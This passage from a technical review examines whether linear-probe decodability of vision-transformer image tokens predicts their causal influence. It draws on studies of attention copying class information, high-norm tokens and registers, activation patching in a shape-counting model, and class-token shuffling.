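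Ranking image tokens by their class identifiability under E would separate the two explanations. If that ranking succeeded, the trained probe would probably be the problem, and if it also failed, the problem would be using any token's decodability to measure its influence. Either result is plausible. Vilas and colleagues found that with E, tokens over the object become decodable earlier and more strongly than tokens over the background, so this ranking would tend to put the object first. In the deeper layers, however, background tokens also score highly, so the ranking would separate object from background less clearly.

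The missing test would take little work because the first script in the guide by Vilas and colleagues already projects the model's internal vectors onto the classes. A researcher would only have to sort the tokens and run the removals. The other untested combination is to put a trained probe on the class token at each block and use the gradient of the probe's loss instead of the loss from E. If the resulting map did as well as the original, a trained decoder would be adequate as long as the score measured an effect on the class token.

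The lack of isolation matters less for the question of whether decodability predicts influence, because whether the probe ranking predicts the drop in accuracy doesn't depend on what the other method measures. How far the failure extends beyond this kind of probe score remains uncertain.

### Noise, position and ties

Ten examples per class are few for a probe with 768 inputs per token. Noise in the scores makes any ranking more random, which could hide a real link between decodability and influence. This is a particular concern for ViT-B/32. When Raghu and colleagues trained 10-shot probes on individual image tokens from a version with a class token, the probes performed "very poorly" on average. They suggest that these tokens remain specific to their own locations, so it is hard to classify the whole image from just one. But a probe on the average of all the tokens did about as well as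 one on the class token until the last several layers.

Their model was pre-trained on JFT-300M, a Google dataset, whereas Vilas and colleagues used one fine-tuned on ImageNet itself, whose tokens may well be easier to decode. The accuracy comparison by Vilas and colleagues partly answers the objection, since probes made of pure noise would not have beaten E in any layer. But it doesn't show that the probes were reliable enough to rank 49 tokens within one photograph, which is harder than being right more often on average. ImageNet has hundreds more training images for each class, so a researcher could repeat the test with 10, 50 and 200 examples per class. If noise is the problem, the ranking should improve as the number of examples grows.

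Some of the separately trained probes may also be better classifiers than others. Raghu and colleagues plotted the accuracy of single-token probes at each position, and such a plot would allow a simple correction, subtracting each position's average score from the token scores at that position before ranking. Vilas and colleagues describe no such step. Still, this flaw may have helped the probes. If the probes in the middle of the frame are better, the ranking will tend to place central tokens first. The center is a sensible guess for where the object is, so in a removal test this order should beat a random one even if the scores held no information about the individual image.

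Class identifiability also ignores differences between tokens that decode well. A token scores 1 whether "zebra" leads the next class by a wide margin or a narrow one. In the last layer of ViT-B/32, decoding with E gives a score of exactly 1 to 60.73% of image tokens, about 30 of 49, and their order depends on how the code breaks ties. The share may differ for the trained probes, but they must have the same problem where they decode well. Gradients have no maximum value, so the gradient map that Vilas and colleagues compared with the probes could make finer distinctions.

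Ties can hide most of a ranking's advantage in the positive test. Suppose that 30 of 49 tokens tie for first place and that these include all 10 tokens that drive the model's decision. In the first 10 steps of the positive test, a perfect ranking would remove all 10 important tokens, the tied ranking would remove 3.3 of them on average, and a random order 2.0. In the negative test, the tied ranking would remove the 19 untied tokens before any of the important ones, while a random order would by then have removed 3.9 of the 10 on average. Ties alone should therefore leave a visible advantage in the negative test if the highest-scored tokens are the important ones. Using the probe's raw output for the correct class instead of its rank would avoid most ties, though raw outputs from separate probes may be on different scales.

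### Where the probe reads and where the token is removed

A probe at layer 8 reads a vector that has been through eight rounds of attention, while removing the patch at the input takes away only what that patch shows. The two methods would therefore give different results for the grass token, which contains copied "zebra" information.

Vilas and colleagues don't specify where in the network they removed tokens for this comparison. They probably removed them at the input, just after adding the position vectors, as they did in another experiment in the same paper. If so, probe scores from early layers had the fairest test, because early tokens still mostly contain information about their own patch, but those tokens are also the hardest to decode. The gradient map is less affected by the difference between the layer where tokens are scored and the layer where they are removed, because it adds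 up contributions from all twelve blocks.

Scores from the last layer would be the least suitable. *The Explainability Illusion* (2026), a study of decoding patch tokens in newer vision transformers, points out that training does not constrain the last layer's patch tokens in models that read only the class token, and therefore uses the second-to-last layer for those models.

A fairer test would remove the tokens at the layer where the probe reads them. *Token Pruning Needs a Protected Sink Token* (2026) describes Monte Carlo Token Pruning, which could do this. From a chosen layer onwards, the model keeps only about 10% of its patch tokens, in randomly chosen square blocks of neighbouring patches. The method uses blocks because keeping scattered single tokens usually changed the prediction too little. It repeats the random selection 1,000 times per image to estimate each token's impact on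 the predicted class. Correlating the impact estimates from layer 8 with the probe scores from layer 8 would compare two measurements of the same vectors.

A simpler alternative is the token influence map in *Token-Based Detection of Spurious Correlations in Vision Transformers*, which records how the prediction changes when the model runs without one token. For the images used here, that would take about 225,000 extra runs (4,595 × 49) of a fairly small model. It would give a value for each token instead of one area for a whole ranking, so the values could be correlated directly with the probe scores. Because patches can be redundant, though, it would work best alongside gradual removal.

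### One model, and no replication so far

Vilas and colleagues analysed seven vision transformers but compared probes and removal only on ViT-B/32, which they call the simplest. Two of the others would have been especially informative. One has an added refinement module that aligns the intermediate vectors of all tokens with the classes, so decodability might match influence more closely there. Another classifies from the average of its final image tokens. Raghu and colleagues found that in the last layer of such a model, a probe on a single token was about as accurate as one on all tokens pooled. That could make the last layer's scores too uniform to rank regions, even though every token contributes to the classification. ViT-B/32 also has large patches, each covering about 2% of the image, so a single token often contains both object and background. Whether the result holds for models with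 smaller patches is unknown.

Nobody appears to have published a replication of the test on a newer model, though later papers take up parts of it. *Looking Beyond The Top-1* (2024) applies the decoding with E to a ViT-L/16, but only to the class token. *Lab Note* (2026) probes several other vision transformers and reports that the class information in early class tokens goes unused. Class tokens have no position in the image, so neither result concerns image regions. The closest work is *Causality ≠ Decodability, and Vice Versa* (2025), which finds a mismatch between the results of probes and activation patching in a ViT-B/32 that counts objects. It samples one object token and one background token per image to compare token types across layers, and doesn't rank the regions of an image.

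*Highly Compressed Tokenizer Can Generate Without Training* (2025) reports a contrasting result for TiTok, a network that compresses an image into 32 tokens. Linear probes on single tokens classified ImageNet images poorly, but their accuracy correlated strongly with the paper's own measure of token importance. Probe scores can therefore be a useful guide to importance even when accuracy is poor. This correlation is easier to obtain than the one Vilas and colleagues looked for, because each probe's accuracy is averaged over many images, which reduces the noise in single scores. TiTok's tokens also don't correspond to patches, and the network encodes images rather than classifying them, so its tokens have no class decision to drive.

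## Class information that attention moves between image regions

Vilas and colleagues removed image tokens and found that probe scores did not significantly predict which ones mattered. One likely reason is that attention copies class information between image tokens, so a token over grass may decode as "zebra" because a zebra is standing next to it.

### A two-token example

Take an image with one object patch and one background patch. Let v be a vector that a linear probe decodes as "zebra". The object token starts as v and the background token starts as 0. Leaving aside normalisation and the value matrix, suppose an attention step adds 0.3 of the object token to the background token:

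object token = v

background token = 0 + 0.3v = 0.3v.

A probe with weights W and no offset gives the background token the class scores W(0.3v) = 0.3(Wv), which are the object token's scores multiplied by 0.3. The classes therefore stay in the same order. Class identifiability depends only on that order, so both tokens score 1. They tie in a ranking by identifiability, even though the background patch supplied none of the evidence.

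If the class token then attends to both tokens, with weights of 0.9 on the object token and 0.1 on the background token, it receives 0.9v + 0.1 × 0.3v = 0.93v. Dropping the background token leaves 0.9v, the evidence that comes directly from the object token. Blanking the object patch at the input leaves no evidence, because the background token then has nothing to copy.

The outcome is different if the class token mostly reads the background token:

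| Evidence for "zebra" at the class token | Weights: object 0.9, background 0.1 | Weights: object 0.1, background 0.9 |
|---|---|---|
| Intact image | 0.93v | 0.37v |
| After dropping the background token | 0.90v | 0.10v |
| After swapping the background patch for another blank one | 0.93v | 0.37v |
| After blanking the object patch | 0 | 0 |

In the right-hand column, dropping the background token removes most of the evidence, but changing what its patch shows removes none, since the new token receives the same 0.3v. The token matters because it carries evidence that its own patch didn't supply. A probe score can't distinguish a carrier from a source either, and a removal test that drops whole tokens will count the carrier as important.

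### Blocking attention in ViT-B/32

Real tokens mix over many layers. Raghu and colleagues measured how strongly each part of the input affects the token at the centre of the image, using gradients averaged over 32 images. About midway through the network, that token began to depend on much of the image. Its own patch still had an especially strong effect, mainly because of the residual connections. The patch had far less effect on the output of the attention step alone.

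Vilas and colleagues tested whether image tokens need attention to one another to encode the class. They zeroed every attention weight between image tokens in ViT-B/32. The share of last-layer image tokens for which the model's own matrix E ranks the correct class first fell from 60.73% to 0.12%, about chance level for 1,000 classes. The share did not change when they instead cut attention between the image tokens and the class token, so the image tokens do not get their class information from the class token.

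The intervention is harsh, and some of the collapse may be general damage from unfamiliar inputs. The test also used E rather than a trained probe, which might still have recovered some class information from isolated tokens, since a patch of stripes is a decent clue by itself. But the result fits the two-token example well, because without attention almost no image token matches the zebra row of E.

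A gentler experiment tried to find out where the information in background tokens comes from. Vilas and colleagues saw two possibilities. Background tokens might copy class information from the object, or the model's idea of a class might include its usual surroundings, so that savannah counts as weak evidence for "zebra". Using the object outlines in ImageNet-S, they removed either the object tokens or the background tokens at the input and decoded what was left in the last layer:

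| Tokens decoded | Correct class first, intact image | Correct class first, after removing the other group |
|---|---|---|
| Object tokens | 71.91% | 44.70% |
| Background tokens | 56.24% | 38.68% |

Background tokens kept more than two thirds of their rate when the object was removed, so copying from the object can't fully explain that rate, and the two-token example oversimplifies by starting the background at zero. Vilas and colleagues conclude that the model has built context into its class prototypes. That seems right, though the shape of the gap or parts of the animal in the large background patches may also have contributed.

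Only the loss of 17.56 points could reflect copying, and it is hard to say how much of it does because Vilas and colleagues report no control that removes the same number of tokens at random. Object tokens lost even more (27.21 points) when the background was removed, so information also flows towards the object, or tokens decode worse when there are fewer of them. Vilas and colleagues also found that, in the early and middle layers, attention raised the correct class's score in a larger share of object tokens than of background tokens, which supports the idea that class information starts at the object.

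### Class tokens and average pooling

How much class information ends up in single image tokens also depends on whether the model classifies from a class token or from the average of its image tokens. Raghu and colleagues found that probes on single image tokens did poorly in a model with a class token, but in the last layer of a model that averages its image tokens, they did nearly as well as a probe on all tokens.

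This makes sense because training pushes every final token in the averaged model towards class information, wherever the token lies in the picture. A probe could then decode "zebra" from both grass and stripes, even if all the evidence in the photograph came from the stripes.

The figures from Vilas and colleagues seem to show the opposite. With E as the decoder, the correct class ranked first for only 52.09% of the last layer's tokens in their averaged model, the lowest rate of their seven models, against 67.04% for the class-token ViT-B/16. Both results can be true, because an averaged readout only needs the correct class to rank first on the mean of the tokens, even if many single tokens get it wrong. A probe trained for one position can also pick up class information that is not aligned with E. The models differed in their training data too, so the comparison doesn't show which readout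 spreads class information further.

### High-norm tokens in the background

The most striking cases of class information moving between image regions come from larger models. In *Vision Transformers Need Registers* (2023), Darcet, Oquab and colleagues studied DINOv2, a family of vision transformers trained without labels. In the largest, DINOv2-g, most image tokens have an output norm (vector length) below 100, but 2.37% have one above 150. The norms of these tokens separate from the rest around layer 15 of 40. The high-norm tokens tend to lie over patches that closely resemble their four neighbours, such as plain background.

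To see what these tokens contain, Darcet and colleagues picked one token at random from each image, either high-norm or normal, and trained a linear classifier on it as if it represented the whole image. They did the same with the class token. Accuracy in percent on five of their fourteen datasets was:

| Dataset | Class token | Normal token | High-norm token |
|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNet | 86.0 | 65.8 | 69.0 |
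| Aircraft | 87.3 | 17.1 | 79.1 |
| Cars | 91.5 | 10.8 | 85.2 |
| Birds (CUB) | 91.3 | 18.6 | 84.9 |
| Pets | 96.9 | 47.8 | 94.1 |

A probe can identify the type of aircraft from a token over empty sky about four times in five, compared with about one time in six from a typical token. The ImageNet gap is surprisingly small by comparison, and later measurements showed larger gaps.

These high-norm tokens have lost much of the information about their own patches. A linear model could recover the exact position of 41.7% of normal tokens but only 22.8% of high-norm ones, and its average position error was 0.79 for normal tokens and 5.09 for high-norm ones. The error in reconstructing a patch's pixels was also higher for high-norm tokens (25.23) than for normal ones (18.38). Darcet and colleagues suggest that large models, after enough training, reuse the tokens of redundant patches to store and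 process information about the whole image.

They then retrained models with a few extra tokens, called registers, which belong to no patch and which the model discards at the output. The high-norm image tokens disappeared. ImageNet accuracy with a linear classifier rose from 84.3% to 84.8% for DINOv2 and changed by at most 0.1 points for two other kinds of model. A model can therefore classify just as well without using background patches to store information. This is good evidence that a hot spot in the sky shouldn't be read as a sign that the sky matters. However, retraining produces a new model, so it can't show what the tokens did in the old one.

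### Moving a high-norm token

*Vision Transformers Don't Need Trained Registers* (Jiang, Dravid and colleagues, 2025) traces the high-norm tokens in unmodified models to a handful of neurons. The paper mainly studies OpenCLIP ViT-B/16, a model trained to match images with captions. In this model, the tokens appear after the MLP in layer 6, where fewer than ten neurons are consistently very active at exactly those positions.

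Jiang and colleagues moved the high-norm tokens by editing such neurons. For each one, they copied its highest activation to a chosen position and set the neuron's activation to zero everywhere else. The high norm then appeared at the chosen position, and the class token attended strongly to that position, as it does to other high-norm tokens. The same edit on randomly chosen neurons had little effect.

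They also moved the high norm out of the image and into an added token that starts as a vector of zeros. Accuracy on ImageNet, measured by matching each image to the class names without further training, stayed at 71.3%. When they silenced the neurons without moving the high norm to another token, accuracy dropped by about 20%. The model needs the carrier, but it makes no difference which patch the carrier is on, or whether it is on a patch at all. This is close to the right-hand column of the two-token example.

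In DINOv2-L, a linear probe on the added token reached 84.5% accuracy on ImageNet, the same as on an ordinary high-norm token and well above the 73.3% for a token from the middle of the image. Because the added token has no image patch, its class information must have reached it through attention, apart from any that came with the copied activations.

Another experiment used this effect to defend against misleading text. CLIP, the model that OpenCLIP reproduces, often misclassifies a photograph when somebody writes the name of another object on it. On about 1,000 such images, these attacks succeeded 50.5% of the time. Moving high-norm tokens onto the text cut this to 7.5%, and painting over the text with its average colour cut it to 7.6%. Becoming a high-norm token therefore seems to remove most of the influence of what the patch shows. If these tokens decode as well as the ones that form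 naturally, a probe would score the text patches highly even though their contents no longer had much influence.

It is less clear that the model needs the class information in these tokens. Jiang and colleagues isolated what the registers contribute to the other tokens in DINOv2-L's last attention layer. This contribution was nearly the same with five added registers as with one (a cosine similarity of 0.985, where 1 means the same direction). They say this supports an earlier proposal that registers act as attention biases, adding much the same vector to every token. If so, the 20% loss could come from removing the bias, and a high-norm token would be decodable and influential for unrelated reasons. The registers probably do more than add a bias, since a single token built to imitate four trained registers matched their contribution less closely (0.834).

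The positions of high-norm tokens are also unstable without any editing. In *Beyond Semantics*, Ro, Choi and Kim (2026) took pairs of crops from the same photograph, shifted by one patch, so that most patches had identical pixels. They measured how far, in patches, the class token's attention would have to move to turn one crop's map into the other's. For CLIP-B/16, the distance was 5.4 for attention to high-norm tokens and 2.5 for attention to the rest. For CLIP-L/14, the distances were 4.4 and 1.3. A heatmap that highlights high-norm tokens would therefore change considerably between two nearly identical images.

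Ro and colleagues also removed the components of CLIP's image tokens that shifted most between crops, which are far more active in high-norm tokens than in others. Linear probes on the remaining vectors classified ImageNet slightly better in all three models they tested. For CLIP-B/16, accuracy rose from 74.82% to 75.54%. So a classifier can do without those components, at least when it sees the other tokens too. Baxevanakis, Karageorgis and colleagues (2026) found something similar for trained registers in *Do All Vision Transformers Need Registers?* Adding all four registers to a classifier that already had DINOv2's class token and average image token changed accuracy by less than 0.2 points in each of three model sizes. Most of the registers' class information seems to duplicate information elsewhere in the model.

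### Architectures where the pattern fails

Among DINOv2 models, Darcet and colleagues saw high-norm tokens only in the three largest sizes, but they also found them in Base-size OpenCLIP and DeiT-III. Baxevanakis and colleagues repeated the analysis on more models. They labelled the 2% of tokens with the largest norms in each model as outliers and trained linear classifiers on single tokens from 200,000 ImageNet images. Two of the models, PVT-b2 and Swin-S, are hierarchical transformers, which progressively merge patches into a coarser grid and have no class token.

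| Model | Normal token | Outlier token | Difference (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| DINOv2-G | 50.04% | 68.33% | +18.29 |
| OpenCLIP-B | 59.22% | 69.48% | +10.26 |
| DeiT3-M | 69.18% | 78.96% | +9.78 |
| Swin-S | 74.12% | 76.16% | +2.04 |
| DINOv2-S | 55.61% | 57.00% | +1.39 |
| PVT-b2 | 69.29% | 63.54% | −5.75 |

Results for the first three models confirm the original finding, though the ImageNet gap for DINOv2-G is much larger than Darcet and colleagues reported. The pattern reverses in PVT-b2, where linear probes predict the class less accurately from outliers than from normal tokens but predict the outliers' position perfectly, perhaps because the outliers occupy the same few places in every image. DINOv2-S has no real outliers, and the tokens that a fixed 2% cut-off labels as outliers are much like the others.

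The loss of local detail was also less uniform than it first appeared. In all three models with a clear gap, outliers were worse for reconstructing pixels. In OpenCLIP-B, however, a linear model correctly predicted the exact position of outliers slightly more often than that of normal tokens (8.19% against 6.76%), though both figures were very low. In DINOv2-L, Baxevanakis and colleagues found tokens that drew a lot of attention without a high norm, so neither attention nor norm can be used as a proxy for the other.

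Norm, decodability and influence are not always highest in the same tokens, as *Norm or Direction?* (Yu and Park, 2026) shows by comparing two models outside the transformer family. VMamba passes information along scans of the image instead of using attention, and MambaOut uses convolutions. Both average their final tokens. MambaOut's high-norm tokens lie on the object, and its own classifier was most accurate when it used only the few tokens with the highest norms. VMamba's high-norm tokens lie mostly in the background, and its accuracy improved as lower-norm tokens were added, so the high-norm tokens are not its main carriers of class information. VMamba's norms also follow one smooth distribution, so its high-norm tokens don't form a separate group.

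Yu and Park measured influence as well. They replaced one final token at a time with the image's average token and recorded the drop in the score of the class. In their example images, the drops covered broad parts of the object in VMamba and a few spots on it in MambaOut. If the readout is purely linear, this measure has a simple form. With N tokens xᵢ, their mean x̄ and the classifier row e_c for the class,

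drop for token i = e_c · (xᵢ − x̄) / N.

A token's influence is its own decoded score minus the average token's, divided by the number of tokens, N. In the last layer of an averaging model with a linear readout, ranking tokens by the score from the model's classifier therefore gives the same order as ranking them by influence. Neither ranking can be used to tell which patch the information came from, because the final tokens already contain information from other patches.

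### Global information or texture

*Decoding the Functional Roles of Register and High-Norm Patch Tokens* (Varma, Rufail and colleagues, 2026) gives a different account of what high-norm tokens do. It analyses DINOv2-small with sparse autoencoders, networks that rewrite a vector as a sum of a few features from a large learned dictionary. Varma and colleagues trained separate autoencoders on registers and on high-norm tokens at layer 8. They then set the five most active features to zero and measured how much the model's representation changed.

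| Features removed from | Similarity drop, five most active | Similarity drop, five least active |
|---|---|---|
| Registers | 48.17% | 47.05% |
| High-norm tokens | 0.31% | 0.28% |
| All tokens, model without registers | 0.65% | 0.30% |
| All tokens, model with registers | 7.86% | 7.39% |

Varma and colleagues conclude that register features are about 150 times more important than the features of high-norm tokens. There are several reasons to doubt the apparent implication that high-norm tokens hardly influence anything.

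The measure is cosine similarity between internal representations, which doesn't show whether the class decision changes. A representation can change a lot without changing the predicted class, or change slightly in the direction that separates two classes. The second column is a bigger problem. If removing the least active register features does almost as much damage as removing the most active ones, the damage can't depend much on what those features represent. Varma and colleagues acknowledge this and ran a follow-up that replaced whole registers with their average value. Replacing one changed almost nothing, but replacing a second caused a drop of about 0.50. They infer that the model tolerates losing one register but, beyond that, fails in much the same way whatever the image shows.

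The autoencoders may have contributed too. The ones trained only on registers or only on high-norm tokens reconstructed the vectors poorly, with a cosine similarity of about 0.63. Replacing a register with such a reconstruction disturbs it no matter which features are removed, which could explain why the two register figures are so close. Running the model on reconstructions with no features removed would show how much of the 48% comes from reconstruction error.

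The choice of model matters most for interpreting the 0.31% drop. Varma and colleagues defined high-norm tokens as the top 2.37% by norm, the share that Darcet and colleagues had measured in DINOv2-g. But DINOv2-small doesn't have the separate group of high-norm tokens found in DINOv2-g, and Baxevanakis and colleagues found that its top 2% of tokens by norm are nearly ordinary. The drop may only show that removing five features from a few ordinary tokens barely affects a small model.

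The same doubt applies to the paper's "texture sink" hypothesis, which holds that high-norm tokens carry texture and background structure instead of information about the whole image. For much of the evidence, Varma and colleagues had Gemma 3, a vision-language model, caption the patches that activated each feature most, and the captions mostly mentioned background and texture. But a caption can only describe what the patch shows, so a token over blue sky that has collected information about an aeroplane would still get a caption about blue sky. A second check, which compared the features with text concepts in CLIP's vector space, gave similar results and partly avoids this problem because it starts from the model's activations.

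The global reading has better support for large models, because both Darcet and colleagues and Jiang and colleagues probed the vectors themselves. The texture reading could well be correct for DINOv2-small, since tokens that were never repurposed should still describe their own patches. Varma and colleagues limit their claims to layer 8 of the small models, but they have also trained autoencoders for DINOv2-large, in which Jiang and colleagues found high-norm tokens and were able to move them. Repeating the ablation on DINOv2-large with a classifier attached, and recording changes in the predicted class, would show whether those tokens affect decisions.

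## At which layers information can be decoded and at which it is used

Through attention, a token can gain class information that its own patch didn't supply. A token may also hold information several layers before that information affects the answer, or still hold it after later layers have stopped using it. A probe at one of those layers correctly identifies what the token contains but misrepresents how important the token is.

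### A vision transformer that counts shapes

In *Causality ≠ Decodability, and Vice Versa*, Huang and Chang fine-tuned an ImageNet-trained ViT-B/32 to count black shapes on otherwise blank images. Each image has 1 to 10 shapes, which are either squares that fill one patch or rectangles that fill three patches in a row, so every patch is fully black or empty. There are 100 images for each count, and the model was trained on three quarters of the 1,000. After 225 epochs, it made no mistakes on the training or test images.

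At each layer, Huang and Chang trained linear probes to predict the total count from a single token. From each image they used the class token, one random token over a shape and one random token over empty background. Random guessing would be right 10% of the time. In the early layers, all the probes did poorly. In the middle layers, accuracy rose steadily for the object tokens and sharply for the class token, which passed 90%. The object tokens passed 90% only in the last layers, where the background tokens also encoded the count well.

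Huang and Chang measured influence with activation patching, which copies internal vectors from one run of the model into another. Their main example uses an image of a square and a rectangle, which the model counts as 2, and the same image without the rectangle, which the model counts as 1. In each of six experiments, they copied certain vectors at one layer, let the model finish, and recorded the difference between its scores for "2" and "1". They repeated this layer by layer.

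| Vectors copied | From → into | Change in the answer | Where it happens |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rectangle | two shapes → one shape | 1 to 2 | Early layers |
| Empty patches in the rectangle's place | one shape → two shapes | 2 to 1 | Early layers |
| Square | two shapes → one shape | 1 to 2 | Middle layers |
| Square | one shape → two shapes | 2 to 1 | Middle layers |
| Class token | two shapes → one shape | 1 to 2 | Last layers |
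| Class token | one shape → two shapes | 2 to 1 | Last layers |

Surprisingly, replacing the square's middle-layer vector in the one-shape image with its vector from the two-shape image made the model answer 2, even though both images contain the same square in the same place. The vector must have carried information about the rest of the two-shape image.

Comparing these results with the probes gives a mismatch in most of the network:

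| Layers | Count decodable from object token | Object token changes the answer | Count decodable from class token | Class token changes the answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Early | Poorly | Yes | Poorly | No |
| Middle | Partly | Yes | Above 90% | No |
| Last | Above 90% | No | Above 90% | Yes |

The readout uses only the class token, so image tokens cannot affect the output after the last attention step. In a test with four shapes, the object tokens stopped affecting it earlier. Copied object vectors had no effect from layer 9 on (layers are numbered 0 to 11), although at least two more attention steps could have used them.

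Huang and Chang's tentative explanation is that attention is still moving information from the object tokens to the class token in the middle layers, but has finished by the last layers. In the middle layers, a change to an object token therefore reaches the class token, while a change to the class token itself is overwritten.

The residual connections make the overwriting easy to picture. Leaving aside normalisation, the final class token is its value at some layer plus everything that later layers add. Suppose that at a middle layer, the class token from the two-shape image favours "2" over "1" by 1 point. Copied into the one-shape run, it meets later updates that favour "1" by 4 points:

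1 − 4 = −3, so the answer stays 1.

If the class token favours "2" by 4 points and the remaining updates subtract only 1, the total is 4 − 1 = 3 and the answer flips to "2". The middle-layer class token in this example also pushes the answer towards "2", but too weakly to change it. A test that only measures whether the answer flips would therefore detect no influence.

### What the count probe leaves out

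The probes predicted only the total count. A token may carry some other quantity that the model uses, in which case a low score means the researcher chose the wrong label. This almost certainly happens in the early layers, where a token over a square encodes little more than a black patch, which is all the model needs from it at that stage. A probe for whether a token covers a shape would presumably do very well there.

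The middle layers are harder to judge. Suppose, for illustration, that each shape's token comes to hold the shape's place in reading order, and that the class token later takes on the highest of these numbers. If the rectangle comes first in the two-shape image, the square's token holds a 2. Copying that token into the one-shape image changes the answer to 2. Copying the square's token from the one-shape image into the two-shape image replaces the 2 with a 1 and changes the answer to 1. Copying the rectangle's token, which holds a 1, changes nothing. These outcomes match the middle-layer results.

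Yet a probe for the total would do badly on these tokens. If a token holds a 3, the image could contain anything from 3 to 10 shapes, and the best guess is 3. With one random shape per image, that guess is right only if the shape happens to be the last one, which has a chance of 1/n in an image with n shapes. Averaged over the ten counts, the best possible accuracy is

(1/10) × (1 + 1/2 + 1/3 + … + 1/10) ≈ 0.29.

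So the probe would score 29% on tokens that contain exactly the number the model uses.

The real model doesn't seem to count this way, because the illustration fails for larger numbers. Huang and Chang copied vectors from an image with a rectangle and three squares into one with only the rectangle. Copying the rectangle's vector raised the answer from 1 to 2 at layers 6 to 8. Also copying one square's vector raised it to 3 at layers 6 and 7. But copying the rectangle's vector with those of any two squares never produced 4, although at least one of these combinations should have done so under the reading-order scheme. In another test, the source image had three shapes and the target again had only the rectangle. Copying the rectangle's vector gave 2 at layers 7 and 8, and never 3. Huang and Chang conclude that these tokens hold an inaccurate version of the total. They may be right, but the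 tokens could also hold a partial result that nobody has trained a probe to detect.

A probe trained on a more local label can agree very closely with an intervention. In *Unveiling the Visual Counting Bottleneck in Vision-Language Models*, Pang, Hou and colleagues (2026) trained a small model to count black stones in pictures of Go boards, with one patch for each point of the board. Their probe predicts whether each of the 361 image tokens shows a black stone, and the sum of its predictions is the count. When they masked the tokens of up to three black stones in the attention step, the model's answer fell in nearly every image by exactly the number masked. With five stones masked, the answer fell by exactly five in roughly three quarters of the images.

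Pang and colleagues trained this model on pictures with at most 49 stones. When pictures had more stones than that, up to 120, the probe's total was still correct, but the model's own answer was always wrong. The image tokens still contained the count, but the rest of the network didn't turn it into the right number.

Huang and Chang's small dataset is another reason for caution. Each probe was trained on about 750 vectors of 768 numbers. With more inputs than examples, a linear probe can usually fit any set of labels perfectly, so it may generalise badly even when the information is there. The small dataset can't be the whole explanation, since probes with the same amount of data exceeded 90% on the class token in the same layers.

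### Mixed states and other tasks

Activation patching also creates internal states that no single image would produce. *Addressing divergent representations from causal interventions on neural networks* (2025) found that such unnatural states are common across many kinds of intervention, and constructed examples in which an unnatural vector activates a hidden pathway, making a false hypothesis seem correct. According to *Right Answer, Wrong Mechanism* (2026), earlier work has shown that patching results contain interaction effects, which grow with the distance between the original and patched vectors.

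In the counting study, each copied vector comes from a real run, which is better than using zeros or noise. But the model has never processed the resulting mixture, in which one token reflects a picture with two shapes while its neighbours reflect a picture with one. For this simple pair, general disturbance is an unlikely explanation, because the answer moved towards the source image whichever image was the source. The results with three and four shapes are less clear, since the two images differ more and the answer sometimes matched neither image's count.

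Huang and Chang checked 20 image pairs and found the same general pattern, but they used only one trained model. Counting is also an unusual task because no single patch can reveal the total before attention has combined several of them. In an ordinary classifier, a patch of stripes is some evidence for "zebra" by itself, so middle-layer tokens may decode better relative to their influence.

Other evidence suggests that the loss of influence with depth is not peculiar to black squares. Wang and Lu (2026), in *Inference Dynamics*, studied classifiers that rely on a visual cue, such as a water background in pictures of birds. They run the model on an image with the cue and on a matched image without it. Then, at one layer, they replace the vectors at the cue's location with those from the cue-free run. Their score for the result is

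W = (score with cue − score after replacement) / (score with cue − score without cue).

Suppose the score for "waterbird" is 8 with the water and 5 without it. If replacing the water's tokens at an early layer lowers the score to 5.3, then W = 2.7/3 = 0.9, so the replacement removes most of the cue's effect. If the same replacement at a late layer lowers the score only to 7.7, then W = 0.3/3 = 0.1.

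Wang and Lu also measure locality, the share of the difference between the two runs that lies at the cue's own location. Across several datasets and architectures, locality fell in earlier layers than W did. Between the two drops, traces of the cue have spread across the image, but its original tokens still control its effect. In later layers, replacing those tokens changes little.

Locality measures the size of a difference between vectors, not decodability, and it depends on how much of the image the cue covers. If water fills 80% of the picture, even a uniform spread gives a locality of 0.8. In a class-token model, W must also reach zero by the end, whatever the image. The order of the changes is more informative. Tokens at the cue's location lost control after information had left them, as one would expect if other tokens take over as carriers.

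Counting in larger vision-language models follows a similar pattern across layers. In 100 pairs of dot images, *Counting Circuits* (2026) found that image tokens strongly affected the answer until about layer 15, after which the last token of the prompt did instead. *Getting to the Point* (2026) reports a comparable transition, at a depth that varies with the model and its training.

### Shuffling class tokens between images

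In the counting model, information could be decoded from the class token at layers well before those where the token could change the answer. *Lab Note* reports the same gap in models that classify ordinary photographs. It is one researcher's informal write-up from January 2026, and neither it nor its February follow-up has been peer-reviewed.

The researcher used five pretrained models (ViT, DeiT, BEiT, DINOv2 and CLIP) and trained a linear probe at every layer to predict the ImageNet class from the class token. In a separate run, the researcher stopped the model at one layer, shuffled the class tokens among the 128 images of a batch, and let the model finish. A zebra photograph, for example, might then continue with its own image tokens but the class token of a teapot photograph. If the later layers depend on the class information in that token, accuracy should fall.

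In all five models, probe accuracy rose gradually with depth, but shuffling did not hurt performance until the last layers. The researcher concludes that the label information in early class tokens is never used.

Shuffling is a gentler intervention than deletion because every token still has realistic values. In *Zero-Ablation Overstates Register Content Dependence in DINO Vision Transformers*, Parodi, Matelsky and Segado (2026) altered the registers, the extra tokens that belong to no patch, in a small DINOv3 model. Setting the registers to zero at every layer lowered classification accuracy from 62.0% to 25.4%. Shuffling them between images left accuracy at 62.0%, so the drop from zeroing does not show that the model depends on the class information that can be decoded from individual registers.

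What shuffling can reveal depends on the readout, which differs among the five models:

| Model | Input to the readout | Effect of shuffling the class token |
|---|---|---|
| ViT, BEiT | Class token | Accuracy falls to chance at the last layer |
| DeiT | Class token and a distillation token, averaged | Falls to chance only with the distillation token switched off |
| DINOv2 | Class token, joined to the average image token | Falls to chance only with the average switched off |
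| CLIP | Average image token | Little effect at any layer |

DeiT's distillation token is a second extra token, trained to match the output of a convolutional network. When the class tokens of DeiT or DINOv2 are shuffled between images, the other part of the readout still comes from the right image and can keep the answer correct. The researcher therefore repeated the test with that part disabled. DINOv2 then lost about the same amount of accuracy at whichever layer the shuffle took place, whereas DeiT lost accuracy only for shuffles in the later layers. In both models, the early class tokens still made little difference.

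The CLIP result is the least informative. The added classifier averages the image tokens, so the class token could affect it only by passing information back to them, but CLIP itself uses the class token to match images to captions. The added classifier was also rather inaccurate, and a probe on the last layer's class token was more accurate.

An older, more drastic experiment supports the main finding. In *What do Vision Transformers Learn?*, Ghiasi, Kazemi and colleagues (2022) kept the class token out of the first 11 layers of a ViT-B/16 and inserted it at the twelfth, with the same starting value for every image. The model still classified 78.61% of ImageNet's validation images correctly, compared with 84.20% normally, so one layer of attention was enough to collect most of the evidence from the image tokens. *Going deeper with Image Transformers* (2021) found that models trained with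 a late class token could be more accurate than models that had one from the start.

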